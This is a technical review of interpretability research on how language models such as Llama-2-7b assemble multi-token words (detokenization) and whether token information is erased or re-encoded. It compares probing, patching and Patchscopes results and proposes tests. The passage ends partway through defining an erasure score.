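At the last token of "northeastern", Llama-2-7b has to turn a state that began as the embedding of "astern" into one that later layers can use as the whole word. Two teams have traced this process, called detokenization, and agree on its outline. In the first few layers, attention brings information from the word's earlier tokens to the last position, and the feed-forward blocks combine it with the last token. In a two-token word, most of what the model needs has reached the last position by layer 2. Feucht and colleagues measure erasure between layers 1 and 9, so erasure may result from this assembly and is unlikely to trigger it.

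### Neurons that respond to whole words

The idea of detokenization came from studies of single neurons. Each neuron in a feed-forward block responds to some pattern in the hidden state by adding its own fixed vector to that state. In work from 2022 that Feucht and colleagues summarise, some early-layer neurons responded to the last tokens of multi-token words, famous names, compound words and LaTeX commands. Some late-layer neurons seemed to do the reverse. One might, for example, respond to _st by promoting rag, which helps the model write "straggler".

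*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* found that a single neuron in the Pythia models could respond to several unrelated items, such as "apple developer" and "Bloomington". Such a neuron can't identify a word by itself, so the model would have to combine several neurons. It is also hard to tell from a neuron's activity alone whether the model needs it to process the word. Later studies therefore looked at the whole hidden state.

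### When the word becomes readable

Kaplan and colleagues first asked whether the hidden state at the last token differs between real words and nonsense. They took 10,000 English words that Llama-2-7b's tokenizer splits, mostly into two or three tokens, and made non-words by shuffling the tokens. Each token kept its usual place, so "ing" still came at the end. They classified each test state as word or non-word by the labels of the four most similar states in a training set. Accuracy was close to chance (50%) in the first few layers, rose quickly between layers 2 and 6, and peaked at 89% at layer 13. Their plots of hidden states run to layer 32, so these layer numbers are probably one higher than in the 2024 erasure study.

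The classifier could have succeeded because the tokens of real words often occur together, whether or not the model recognises a word. To check this, Kaplan and colleagues repeated the test at the second-to-last token of words with three or more tokens. Accuracy there was at most 61%, which they took as evidence that the whole word matters. The control is useful but incomplete, because the model has seen two familiar transitions between tokens by the last token of a three-token word and only one by the second-to-last. Familiarity alone could therefore explain part of the difference. The real words that the classifier rejected were often rare, such as "Unitarianism", which also suggests that familiarity plays a part.

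A second experiment tested whether the state identifies the specific word. Kaplan and colleagues took words that are normally single tokens and split them at random into two to five pieces, for example "cats" into "ca" and "ts". They compared the hidden state at the last piece with every vector in the model's input embedding table. If the closest vector was the original word's, they counted the word as recovered. In Llama-2-7b, recovery peaked at over 80% around layer 15, and the method recovered 93.2% of the words in at least one layer.

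The model also recovered some misspelled words. For example, dropping a letter turns "development" into "develoment", which the tokenizer splits into "de", "vel" and "oment". For such errors, the state at the last position matched the correctly spelled word in about 40% of cases at the best layer, and in 66% in at least one layer. A fixed table of exact token sequences would not produce this result unless it also contained the misspellings, so what the model has stored must tolerate some variation.

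Words such as "northeastern" have no embedding of their own to compare with, so Kaplan and colleagues used Patchscopes, a method of inserting a hidden state into a different prompt and checking what the model generates. Their prompt was "Repeat this word twice: 1) X 2)", where X was the state from the word's last token. With states from layers 5 to 7, Llama-2-7b wrote out all the tokens of the word in 64% of cases. For 22.6% of the words, it failed to do so with the state from any layer.

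Kaplan and colleagues suggest that the model may have no stored entry for the words the method never recovered. That is possible, but the method could also fail on stored words. It inserts a vector from the middle of the network where the model normally gets an embedding, and it counts a single wrong token as a failure. The 22.6% is therefore better read as an upper limit on the share of the tested words that the model has not stored.

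A success can also be interpreted in more than one way, because a state that held the tokens separately could in principle produce the same answer. This kind of copying probably doesn't explain most of the successes, since Morand and colleagues could rarely regenerate random token sequences, though they used a different method and model.

Kaplan and colleagues found further evidence that one vector can replace several tokens. They took the earliest state from which Patchscopes recovered a word, mapped it into the model's embedding space, and added it to the vocabulary as a new entry. They trained two correction matrices for the new entries but left the model's own weights unchanged. With about 10,100 new entries, Llama-2-7b predicted the next token of Wikipedia text correctly 51.9% of the time, compared with 52.2% for the original model. When the entries were instead made by averaging the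 embeddings of each word's tokens, accuracy was 47.3%.

Patchscopes recovered only 16% of the Arabic words that Kaplan and colleagues tried to add, compared with about 73% of those from English Wikipedia. Llama-2-7b may have learned fewer Arabic words, so results about English words may not hold for languages that made up little of a model's training text.

### What attention and the feed-forward blocks contribute

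To find out where the last position gets its information, Kaplan and colleagues measured attention weights in 5,571 two-token words. An attention weight is the share of attention that one position gives to another. They compared the weight from the second token to the first with the weight from an ordinary one-token word to whatever preceded it. In layers 1 and 2, the weight was higher within split words. From layer 3 to layer 17 it was lower. (These layer numbers follow the same system as the erasure study.)

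Kaplan and colleagues conclude that the model first gathers information from the earlier tokens and then largely stops attending to them. The second claim is slightly too strong for the late layers, because attention within split words was again higher in layers 18, 21, 25, 27, 29 and 30. Attention weights are only indirect evidence, since a high weight does not guarantee that useful information moved between tokens.

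They compared each feed-forward block's output with the embedding table, this time using misspelled words. In 70% of cases, at least one block added a vector whose closest match was the intended word. This usually happened a few layers before the hidden state itself matched the word, as one would expect if the blocks supply the word. The paper's introduction gives 85% for words with such an update, but the section that describes the experiment reports 70% and uses 85% for something else, so 70% is safer to cite.

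The researchers then split words such as "eating" into "eat" and "ing", and set to zero only those feed-forward updates at the last token that matched the whole word. This affected about 5% of the layers. Recovery of the word fell from 85% to 18%, while removing the same number of random updates made little difference. The size of the drop is partly built into the test, because the researchers removed the vectors that pointed towards the word and then measured whether the state still pointed towards it.

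A test on capital cities avoids this problem because it measures whether the model can use the word. Llama-2-7b named a country's capital correctly 95% of the time when the country's name was intact and 88% when it was in two pieces. Removing random updates lowered this to 74%, while removing the updates that matched the country's name lowered it to 41%. The model seems to need those updates to use the name, although the random removals show that part of the damage comes from removing any updates at all.

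Busigin and Pinter wanted to separate the roles of attention and the feed-forward blocks more cleanly. They also split single-token words, so that they could compare each split word with its intact form. Their measure, canonicity, is the cosine similarity at layer 30 between the hidden state of the split word's last piece and that of the intact word. A value of 1 means the two states point in the same direction. Canonicity also predicts the model's behaviour. In the highest fifth of splits by canonicity, the model's top prediction for the next token matched its prediction for the intact word 78% of the time, compared with 24% in the lowest fifth.

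They then built pairs of split words that share one piece, where the model reconstructs one word well and the other badly. "Poor" (po, or) and "error" (err, or) share their last piece, but canonicity is 0.91 for "poor" and 0.48 for "error", so the difference must come from the information that attention moves from the first piece. "Folder" (fo, lder) and "food" (fo, od) share their first piece, but canonicity is 0.94 for "folder" and 0.51 for "food". Attention has almost the same information to move in both words, so the difference must come from how the model combines it with the last piece.

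Activation patching shows which component is responsible. The researchers run the model on "error" but replace the output of one component at the last piece with its output from "poor". They then let the model finish and check how closely the final state resembles "poor". The result is the share of the gap that the replacement closes:

gap closed = (patched − failed) / (successful − failed)

Replacing the output of layer 1's attention block in pairs like "poor" and "error" raised the average similarity from 0.44 to 0.69. Successful splits averaged 0.91, so this closed 53% of the gap, more than replacing any other single component did. The replacement also raised the share of top predictions that matched those for the intact word from 3.5% to 27.6%, while a replacement from an unrelated word raised it only to 3.9%.

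In pairs like "folder" and "food", where the last piece varies, replacing the attention output of layer 1 closed just 1% of the gap, while replacing the output of its feed-forward block closed 53%. Replacing the attention output also happened to close 53% in pairs where the first piece varies. The outcome therefore depends on attention when the first piece varies and on the feed-forward block when the last piece varies. Because the two 53% figures come from different sets of pairs, they don't show that the blocks contribute equally to a single effect.

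Three of the layer's attention heads (units that each collect information in their own way) account for most of the effect and together close 39% of the gap. The vectors they write point only very slightly towards the embedding of the intact word, with an average cosine similarity of 0.053. Busigin and Pinter describe this as a nudge that depends on the first token. The feed-forward block has to build the finished word from this nudge and the last piece, because the nudge doesn't contain the word itself.

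Whether the model reconstructs a word well is settled early. Busigin and Pinter computed the average difference between the layer 2 states of well and badly reconstructed words and used it to predict the outcome for other words. This method ranked a successful split above a failed one 94% of the time for isolated words and 97% of the time for words in Wikipedia sentences. The test left out the middle 60% of splits, where the outcome is less clear, so the method would probably be less accurate on a random sample. The results still suggest that later layers rarely correct a word's representation if it is badly wrong by layer 2.

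### Longer words and other models

Words with more pieces need a few more layers before the last position represents the whole word. For these words, Busigin and Pinter replaced the entire hidden state at the last piece, layer by layer, in pairs that differ only in the first piece, such as "anticipation" (ant, ic, ipa, tion) and "participation" (part, ic, ipa, tion). In Llama-2-7b, the replacement closed 80% of the gap by layer 2 for two-token splits, by layer 5 for three-token splits, and by layer 6 for six-token splits.

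The middle pieces help carry information forward. When Busigin and Pinter replaced the states at all middle positions with those from the badly reconstructed word, canonicity at the last piece fell by up to 9% for three-token splits and 21% for five-token splits. The middle pieces are the same in both words, so the drop must come from information about the first piece that they had picked up through attention. Each middle position does this for only two or three layers, starting about one layer after the position before it.

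The same division between attention and the feed-forward blocks appeared in all twelve models tested, but the depth varied. The best predictor of depth was how a model represents word order. Some older models, such as GPT-2, learn a separate vector for each position in the text and add it to the token's embedding. Llama and many other newer models use rotary encoding, which makes attention depend on the distance between two tokens. BLOOM uses ALiBi, which reduces attention in proportion to that distance.

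| Position method | Models tested | Two tokens | Three tokens | Four tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotary | 6 | 1 to 3 | 2 to 5 | 5 to 6 |
| ALiBi | 1 | 5 | 10 | 17 |
| Learned vectors | 5 | 5 to 10 | 8 to 14 | 11 to 17 |

The last three columns give the layer by which replacing the last piece's state closed at least 80% of the gap. Busigin and Pinter suggest, but have not tested, that a rotary model can find the previous token in one step, while a model with learned vectors must first determine which token that is. Model size, tokenizer and training data don't separate the groups, but with only twelve existing models, some other difference between older and newer designs could be responsible. If the pattern holds and erasure depends on assembly, erasure should occur deeper in GPT-2 or OPT than in Llama.

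Some of the preference for joining particular tokens is visible in a model's weights before it reads any text. Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, studied the first attention layer of the smallest GPT-2. They started from the score that decides how much attention a token at position i gives to one at position j:

s(i, j) = x(i) · W · x(j) + b · x(j), where x(i) = (e(i) + p(i)) / σ(i)

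Here e is the token's embedding, p is the vector for its position, σ is a scaling factor, and W and b are fixed weights of the attention head. Multiplying this out gives six terms. One of them, e(i) · W · e(j) / (σ(i)σ(j)), measures how strongly one token attracts the attention of another. It depends on the two tokens, and on their positions only through the scaling.

Kamoda and colleagues computed this term for the token iens against all 50,257 entries in the vocabulary. In one attention head, _sap scored highest, which gives "sapiens", followed by Al, which gives "Aliens". For "Jackson", "Peter", "Jesse" and "Michael" scored high in the same head. The head's scores reached 0.88 at identifying token pairs common in web text, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Other terms, which depend on position, push attention towards nearby tokens. A token in GPT-2 therefore tends to attend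 to a neighbour that often comes before it.

This is only the beginning of the process. Kamoda and colleagues did not examine how the feed-forward blocks use the information, and they acknowledge that the weights they studied don't explain why the model combines some tokens and leaves others separate. A head that favours common pairs would also respond to pairs that form no unit of meaning. The result may not apply to the first layer of Llama-2-7b, layer 0. Busigin and Pinter found no effect from replacing any component in that layer when the first piece varied, and the transfer began in layer 1.

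### Stored words or composition

The two teams disagree about what the feed-forward blocks do. Kaplan and colleagues think the blocks act as a memory that retrieves a stored representation of the word and adds it to the state once attention has gathered the pieces. Busigin and Pinter think that layer 1's feed-forward block computes the word by a continuous transformation, and that their results rule out the retrieval of separate stored entries.

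Their main evidence comes from multiplying the block's output at the last piece by factors between 0 and 4. With a factor of 0, which removes the output, canonicity was 0.78. It rose smoothly to 0.95 at a factor of 1, the normal strength, and then declined. They argue that a block that worked like a switch would have produced a threshold or a sudden step.

I think this reasoning would only work if the experiment had changed the block's input, so

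 the smooth curve is weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose the block did look up a single stored vector for "poor" and add it to the state. Halving that vector would still move the state only part of the way towards "poor", and the similarity could change just as smoothly. A better test would blend the attention signals from two words in different proportions. If the block's output then jumped from one word to the other, that would favour retrieval, while a gradual shift would favour composition.

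The positions are also closer than they sound. Kaplan's "soft" lexicon, which has several vectors per word, is hard to distinguish from a continuous transformation. Composition also needs stored knowledge, because the link between the pieces "po" and "or" and the meaning of "poor" is arbitrary. The remaining disagreement is about how the knowledge is organised, particularly whether one could ever isolate the part of a block that belongs to a single word.

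The answer may also depend on the kind of word. Busigin and Pinter studied only words that the tokenizer normally keeps whole, because they needed the intact word for comparison. The model will rarely have seen "poor" as po and or in training, so it has had little chance to memorise that sequence. But the tokenizer normally splits "northeastern" in the same way, so the model could have learned its four tokens as a fixed pattern. Busigin and Pinter say they can't tell whether their mechanism also applies to words like this. The feed-forward experiments by Kaplan and colleagues have the same limit, because they used misspelled or artificially split single-token words. Only their word-recognition, Patchscopes and attention tests used words that the tokenizer normally splits.

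### Where erasure falls in the sequence

Feucht and colleagues first measure erasure at layer 1, when assembly is already well under way. In Llama-2-7b, replacing the last piece's state after that layer closes 60.5% of the gap for two-token splits. By their second measurement, at layer 9, the figure has passed 80% even for six-token splits. This order fits their description of erasure as a "footprint" left by the process that forms words.

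However, the 80% mark doesn't prove that the word is complete. Replacing the whole state at layer 2 transfers everything in it, including any information about the first piece that the model has not yet combined with the last, so later layers could still be combining them. Removing any single feed-forward output after layer 3 barely lowered canonicity, which stayed above 0.93. This suggests that later layers aren't needed for the combining, but several of them could each do part of it without any single one being essential.

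By other measures, assembly happens later. Patchscopes works best with states from layers 5 to 7, in the middle of the erasure window, and the state most often matches the intact word's embedding around layer 15, after the window. These figures are compatible because a state can contain enough information for later layers to finish the word long before it resembles the word's embedding. But they mean that erasure comes after the pieces are combined and probably overlaps with later refinement.

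The comparison also mixes different kinds of words. The layer 2 figure comes from words artificially split into two tokens and shown without context, while the main evidence for erasure comes from names and naturally split words in running text. A four-token name such as "Barack Obama" might not be assembled until layer 5 or later, and assembly would then overlap with many of the layers where erasure happens. Nobody has measured both effects on the same words.

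If assembly does cause erasure, the attention results suggest how the previous token might be erased. At the end of a split word, attention to the previous token falls below the level for ordinary words from layer 3 onwards. The state therefore receives less new information about that token while the feed-forward blocks are adding information about the whole word. Information about the previous token could then fade without any component removing it.

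This can't explain why the last token also becomes hard to read, since its embedding was in the state from the start. A possible explanation comes from *Neurons in Large Language Models* (Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis, 2024), which found early-layer neurons in Meta's OPT models that respond to one token or a few variants of it. The largest model has 5,351 of them. Over 80% of these neurons add a vector that points away from the token that triggered them. They seem to subtract the current token from the state, so its disappearance need not be a side effect of other information accumulating there.

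These neurons are at best part of the explanation for erasure. By definition, they respond to their token whatever comes before it, so they would subtract "Wars" in "the Wars of the Roses" as well as in "Star Wars". This behavior fits the gradual decline on ordinary text better than the sharp drop at the end of a name. A neuron that responded to the whole sequence and subtracted its last token would be a better candidate. Voita and colleagues found neurons that respond to sequences of two or three tokens, but they report subtraction only for neurons that respond to a single token. They also inferred the subtraction from the neurons' weights and did not switch the neurons off to see what changed.

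No published experiment appears to have intervened on erasure itself, so it remains a guess whether assembling a word causes erasure and whether erasure helps the model process the word. To test the first, researchers could replace the layer 1 attention output at the end of "poor" with the output from a badly reconstructed word. If the token "or" then stayed readable in later layers, assembly would probably be the cause of erasure. To test the second, they could prevent erasure by adding the lost token information back between layers 3 and 9. If the model still processed the word normally, erasure would be a harmless by-product. If its predictions got worse, for instance because it began to process "or" as a separate word, erasure would be part of how the model processes the whole word.

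## Whether the token information is lost or only harder to read

There are at least three possible reasons why a linear probe can no longer recover "Star" from the hidden state at "Wars" in later layers. Those layers may have overwritten the token, so that no method could recover it from that state. They may instead have replaced the separate traces of "Star" and "Wars" with a code for the whole title. The tokens would follow from that code, but a linear probe couldn't recover them. Or the state may still contain the tokens in a simple form, but the probe was trained mostly on ordinary positions, where the form is different.

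Feucht and colleagues suggest that the tokens "may be overwritten" as the model represents the concept of *Star Wars*, but their probes can't distinguish lost information from information that is only harder to read. If a mismatch between the probes and the model's representations explained the whole effect, erasure would be evidence more about the probes than about how models form words.

### Why a probe can fail on a word the model knows

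To recognise the token "ing", a probe needs one direction shared by the states at the ends of all "ing" words. If such a direction exists, the probe can learn it from some of the words and apply it to the rest. But if the model gave each word its own vector, unrelated to all the others, the vectors for two "ing" words would be no more alike than the vectors for any other two words.

In that case, the probe can only memorise. If 100 such words each have a random vector of 4,096 numbers and length 1, the probe's row of weights for ing can be the sum of those vectors. Two random vectors of this kind are nearly perpendicular, with a dot product typically about 0.016 above or below zero. Each of the 100 words therefore scores about 1, give or take 0.16, while a new word scores about 0, give or take 0.16, whether or not it ends in ing. The probe would succeed on words from its training text and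 fail on new ones, even though each state identifies its word perfectly.

A whole-word code determines the tokens only if it preserves the exact written form. Llama-2-7b splits "Hawaii" and "hawaii" differently, so if a state recorded only the meaning, you couldn't tell from it whether the previous token was _Hawai or ai. The information about that token would be lost, not just re-encoded.

This matters for the 2024 results because the median test sequence never occurred in the probes' training text. The probes could not have memorised vectors for most of the names, so they could succeed only by using directions that many words share. Most ordinary sequences were also absent from that text, yet the probes stayed accurate on them for longer. The experiment therefore supports the claim that the shared directions for a word's tokens weaken quickly at its end, which is narrower than the claim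 that the token information is literally erased.

A mismatch is less likely for a fragment such as "ing" than for a word such as "Young". Because "ing" occurs mostly at the ends of words, the offset-0 probe learned it mainly from the kind of position where it later fails. "Young" ends the name "Neil Young" but also begins ordinary phrases such as "Young people". Even for "Young", one row of weights can combine two directions, one for each use, if the training text has enough examples of both. The 2024 sample may have been too small to provide them.

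### Evidence that the information survives

Using Patchscopes, Kaplan and colleagues found that Llama-2-7b can regenerate most split words from a single state taken from layers 5 to 7. Probe accuracy is already falling at those layers, so the state must still identify these words while their tokens are becoming hard to read. It need not contain the tokens, since a model that has identified a word can write it from memory. For familiar words, the result is good evidence against complete overwriting. It fits re-encoding well but doesn't rule out a mismatch.

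In *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (June 2026), a study of ordinary text, Rizwan, Haider and colleagues trained linear probes to identify the current token in Llama, Gemma and Qwen models. The probes did well in the earliest layers and worst around the middle of the network. Accuracy partly recovered in later layers, then fell again near the end.

The recovery matters because these models mostly read in one direction, so earlier positions have no access to the token at position i, written x(i). If the preceding text is known, then

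I(x(i); h(i, ℓ)) ≤ I(x(i); h(i, ℓ−1))

where I is again mutual information. A layer can preserve what the state reveals about its own token or lose some of it, but can't add to it. If a probe reads the token better in a late layer than in a middle one, the likely explanation is that the middle layer had the information in a less readable form. The preceding text can also help a probe guess the token, so some of the recovery could come from context. The argument also fails for one of the models, KaLM, because its positions can attend to later tokens.

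Late recovery of the previous token would be much weaker evidence that the information was never lost than late recovery of the current token. Attention could fetch "Star" again from its own position and add it to the state at "Wars".

Rizwan and colleagues used a different kind of probe from the 2024 study. It multiplies the hidden state by a square matrix, adds a constant vector, and compares the result with every vector in the model's input embedding table. For a state of 4,096 numbers, the matrix has about 17 million weights, roughly an eighth as many as a Llama-2-7b erasure probe. It should work better on rare tokens, because it can recognise a token absent from its training text if the same transformation works for that token. However, its accuracy also falls if the model stops arranging tokens as the embedding table does, even when a probe with separate weights for each token could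 still identify them.

Their results don't settle the question for erasure, because they averaged over all positions and did not separate the last tokens of words. Their low point also comes later, at about 40 to 60% of the way through the network. That would be roughly layers 13 to 19 in Llama-2-7b, well after the drop between layers 1 and 9. Feucht and colleagues probed every layer and don't mention a late recovery at the ends of names.

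The 2026 study also suggests that wording still affects the states where probes perform worst. The researchers compared sentences in groups of three, such as "A motorcycle is parked inside of a building", a paraphrase, and a version with "outside" in place of "inside". In the middle layers, the original sentence's vector was especially likely to be closer to that of the similarly worded version than to that of the paraphrase. This is weak evidence about individual tokens, because each vector represented a whole sentence and the similarly worded version also described a similar scene. Rizwan and colleagues caution that probes show what can be recovered without establishing what causes it, and they leave non-linear analysis of the middle layers to future work.

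### What injectivity proves

Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, argue that transformers don't lose their input at all. A function is injective if different inputs always give different outputs. Their theorem concerns r(s), the final hidden state at the last token of a prompt s:

if s ≠ s′, then r(s) ≠ r(s′)

This holds with probability 1 for a standard one-directional transformer if the vocabulary and maximum text length are finite and the components are real-analytic (a strict form of smoothness). Training must also start from weights drawn at random from a continuous distribution and take a finite number of gradient-descent steps of limited size.

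The proof takes two different prompts and treats the squared distance between their final states as a function of the model's weights. Because this function is real-analytic, it is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set that randomly drawn weights have zero probability of landing in. The first case is impossible because some weights give the two prompts different final states, for example by making the last position attend almost entirely to a token that differs between them. The researchers then show that gradient descent has zero probability of moving the weights into the set where the distance is zero.

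The theorem rules out only perfect overwriting. Changing "Star" to another token must change the final state at "Wars", but the theorem sets no minimum for the change. It also doesn't imply that a linear probe, or even a later layer of the model, could identify the token from that state.

Nikolaou and colleagues compared the last-token states of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, and found no two that matched. In Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair was 0.001 apart after the first layer, 0.129 in the middle and 0.620 at the end. They also added every possible next token to each of the ten prompts with the closest states, and again found no matches in GPT-2 Small or Gemma3-1B. The distances are far above their threshold for a match, which was one millionth. But these are absolute distances, and the norms of hidden states often grow with depth, so the increase across layers doesn't show that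 tokens become easier to distinguish.

The researchers also built an algorithm, SIPIT, that recovers a whole prompt from the hidden states of one layer. At the first position, it tries candidate tokens until the model produces the observed state. It keeps that token and repeats the process at each later position. On 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, SIPIT recovered every token from GPT-2 Small's states in 28 seconds on average. Trying tokens in random order took over an hour.

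This result doesn't refute erasure, because SIPIT uses the state at every position. It recovers "Star" from the state at "Star", so its success doesn't show that the state at "Wars" also contains that token. When it reaches "Wars", it has already recovered the preceding text and can run the model on each candidate token. With this help, the state at "Wars" is enough to identify the current token, but a linear probe has only the state. Nikolaou and colleagues say that recovering the prompt from the final state alone is possible in principle, but they leave an efficient method to future work.

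They nevertheless conclude that when a probe fails, missing information is not the reason. This is true in their theorem's sense of information, but that sense rules out overwriting almost by definition. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) uses a more practical standard and counts a model as invertible if one can find a function that recovers the input. By that standard, a token is lost if its remaining effect on the state is too small or too irregular for any feasible method to use. Experiments are needed to determine whether this happens at the ends of words.

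### How a model can still copy a word exactly

A model could copy most of a word exactly even if the word's last position had lost all information about its tokens, because the earlier positions keep their own states and attention can read "Star" where it first appeared. Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, found that models copy text by two routes. Token induction heads attend to the next token to copy and reproduce text one token at a time. Concept induction heads attend to the end of the next word and transfer the whole word at once.

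To find the concept heads, the researchers wrote prompts in two halves. The first half contained random tokens followed by a multi-token item such as "waxwing" (w, ax, wing). The second half repeated only the random tokens and the item's first token, w. In another version, they replaced the whole first half with different random tokens, so the model had nothing to copy. They then moved the output of one attention head at a time from the intact version into the altered one, at the position just before the second w.

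A concept head is one whose output makes the token "ax" more likely after "w". Since the researchers intervene before "w", the head must carry information about more than the next token. To find token heads, they replaced the name with random tokens and measured the probability of the next one. They tested Llama-2-7b, Llama-3-8b, OLMo-2-7b and Pythia-6.9b, using 1,024 CounterFact subjects as the names. Few heads ranked highly on both scores. Some heads also made later tokens of random sequences more likely, but the largest such effect was at most a third of the largest effect for names.

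The two kinds of head tend to attend to different tokens. In Llama-2-7b, a head's concept score correlated with its attention to the last token of a name (0.44), and its token score correlated with its attention to the next token (0.63). The last position of a name therefore seems to hold something that later layers use as a whole word.

To see what each route contributes, Feucht and colleagues replaced the outputs of the top-ranked heads with their averages over 1,024 Pile documents, then had the models copy or translate lists of ten words. Without its token heads, Llama-2-7b could no longer copy nonsense, but its translation was intact. Removing concept heads hurt translation, synonyms and antonyms but not exact copying. The model could still copy lists of English words with either set removed. Results were similar for Llama-3-8b and OLMo-2-7b, but the effect of removing token heads was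 less clear in Pythia-6.9b.

When the researchers removed 32 token heads from Llama-2-7b and asked it to repeat a sentence, it paraphrased, for example changing "my comments to his lines" to "my comments on his lines". In a translation experiment, they moved the outputs of 80 concept heads from a Spanish–Italian prompt to a Japanese–Chinese one. The model then tended to translate the Spanish word into Chinese.

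This pattern supports re-encoding. The concept heads carry enough information for the model to write out a familiar word, but not always enough to preserve the exact wording of a sentence. However, a head uses only part of a hidden state, so the token information could still be in a part that these heads don't use.

Token heads are a problem for a strong version of overwriting, in which the token information is lost. To copy the final piece of "waxwing", a token head would normally find the earlier "wing" by the trace of "ax" in its state, then copy "wing" itself. Overwriting should make both tokens hard to recover from that state. Either the head can use traces that the probes miss, or the model has to supply the last piece another way, perhaps through the concept heads. The token-copying tests don't show which is true because they used random sequences, which shouldn't form words. Running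 the same test on the last pieces of familiar words would distinguish the two explanations.

Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025), in *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, used these heads to separate meaning from spelling. A head determines what to transfer from a state h by multiplying it by two weight matrices, V and then O. The researchers added up these products for the 80 top-ranked heads of one kind:

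L = Σ O · V

Multiplying a hidden state by L extracts what those heads would take from it. This gives a "concept lens" with concept heads and a "token lens" with token heads.

They tested the lenses on sums such as Athens − Greece + China, which should give Beijing. Each word's vector came from Llama-2-7b's hidden state at the word's last token, after a short phrase such as "She travelled to". An answer was correct if, among all the words in the task, the right word's vector was closest to the result. The concept lens was 80% accurate, compared with 47% for raw hidden states. The token lens was better for changes in spelling or grammar, such as coding − code + dance = dancing. Reducing a lens from 4,096 dimensions to 256 did not lower accuracy.

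The last token therefore contains information about written form, which a linear transformation the model already uses can extract. This makes complete overwriting less plausible, but the test is much easier than recovering a token. The correct answer comes from a small set of words instead of the full vocabulary, the researchers chose the best layer for each task, and many of the words are probably single tokens.

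The token lens would be more useful if researchers applied it directly to erasure. They could multiply the states at the ends of split words by L in layers 9 and above, then compare the results with those for the same tokens elsewhere. If the results matched, the model's own heads could still extract tokens that the probes had missed.

### Tests that could separate the explanations

The simplest test for a mismatch is to train linear probes only on the last tokens of words and names. The researchers would have to hold out whole words, not just sentences, and make sure that the tokens of those words appeared in other training words. If accuracy recovered on the held-out words, the original probes had learned the wrong form. If it stayed low, the explanation would have to be overwriting or re-encoding.

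A non-linear probe could recognise more complicated codes, but its success would be harder to interpret. Hewitt and Liang point out in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) that a powerful enough probe with enough training data can learn any task from a representation that loses no information. Nikolaou and colleagues show that the final states lose no information in this strict sense, so a large enough probe could learn to identify each word and memorise its spelling. Under re-encoding, it should do well on training words in new sentences but poorly on new words.

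A stricter test uses the same word split into tokens in two different ways, so that the word no longer determines its tokens. The model would have to recover the word well from both splits, since otherwise the states would differ for other reasons. The table shows how accurate each probe should be under each explanation, compared with ordinary positions in the same layer.

| Test at the last token | Overwriting | Re-encoding | Mismatch |
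|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe trained on last tokens, new words | Low | Low | High |
| Non-linear probe, training words in new sentences | Low | High | High |
| Last-token probe, which of two splits the model received | Low | Low | High |

The real results would probably be less tidy, because a state could contain both a whole-word code and weak traces of the tokens.

Control tasks measure how much of a probe's accuracy comes from memorising. Hewitt and Liang gave every word a random label and trained a probe to predict it. Since the labels have no pattern, the probe can succeed only by memorising each word's label. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the random one.

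They tested this on part-of-speech tagging with ELMo, an older language model. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the random one, for a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of only 4.5 points. The two probes did almost equally well on the real task, but the larger one was much better at memorising. Accuracy alone can also mislead when one compares layers. The linear probe did slightly worse on ELMo's second layer than on its first, yet its selectivity was 5.4 points higher, probably because individual words were easier to recognise in the first layer.

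This control has to be changed to work for the current token. Hewitt and Liang label words at random, but in the erasure experiment the token is itself the label the probe predicts. If researchers gave each token the name of a different one, a linear probe could rearrange its rows and do just as well. They would have to assign a random token to each whole word, such as "patrolling". If the probe learned these labels as easily as the real last tokens, it would probably be memorising words in both cases. If it did better on the real tokens, some shared directions must have survived.

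*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) similarly adapts its controls. Its probes could have scored well just by detecting a state's position in the chain of reasoning, so one control shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. For Llama 3.1 8B, the real probes scored an average of 0.284 higher than this control, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

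*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks are a poor match for real language because the best solution to one is pure memorisation. That property is useful for studying erasure, where the question is whether the probe has to memorise. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) offers another measure, the length of the shortest description of the labels given the hidden states. A single rule covering all words that end in "ing" would need a much shorter description than a separate entry for each word.

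Probes alone can't show whether the model uses what they find, so a causal test is necessary. Researchers could ask a model to repeat a name while letting it attend only to the name's last token, and only from layer 9 onwards, because the tokens are still easy to read before then. If the model repeated real names but failed on invented ones made from the same pieces, it would be relying on a stored whole-word code. If it repeated both, the tokens would probably have survived. The linear probes would have to confirm that the invented names also show erasure, since otherwise their tokens would be easy to repeat under any explanation.

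## The erasure score

Accuracy curves average over thousands of positions, so they can't show whether a model treats a particular stretch of text as a unit. Feucht and colleagues therefore turned the pattern at the ends of names and split words into an erasure score, ψ, which rates any span of neighbouring tokens. A span scores high if the tokens inside it become harder to read in the early layers while the tokens just before it do not. Feucht and colleagues call the score a heuristic, and there is no theory of what value a real lexical item should have.

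### The drop at one position

The score uses the probability that a probe assigns to the correct token, not just whether that token comes first. For position t and offset i, the drop is

δ(t, i) = P₁(t, i) − P_L(t, i)

where P₁ is the probability that the layer 1 probe gives to the token at position t + i, and P_L is the same probability at a later layer L. Feucht and colleagues set L = 9 for both Llama models. If the probability falls from 0.9 to 0.1, the drop is 0.8. A negative drop means that the token became easier to read.

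The score is probably too low for words built from rare tokens, because many vocabulary entries appeared only a few times in the probes' training data. If the layer 1 probe gives a rare token a probability of only 0.05, that probability can drop by at most 0.05, however thoroughly later layers remove the token. This should affect Llama-3-8b more than Llama-2-7b, because its vocabulary is four times as large. Llama-3-8b's highest score on Wikipedia text is lower (0.573, compared with 0.685), but other differences between the models could explain that.

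### From drops to a score

For a span of n tokens that starts at position p and ends at position q, the score is

ψ = [δ(q, 0) + Σ s(t, i) · δ(t, i)] / (1 + 2n)

The sum runs over every position t from p to q and over the offsets −2 and −1. The sign s(t, i) is −1 if the predicted token lies before the span (t + i < p) and +1 otherwise.

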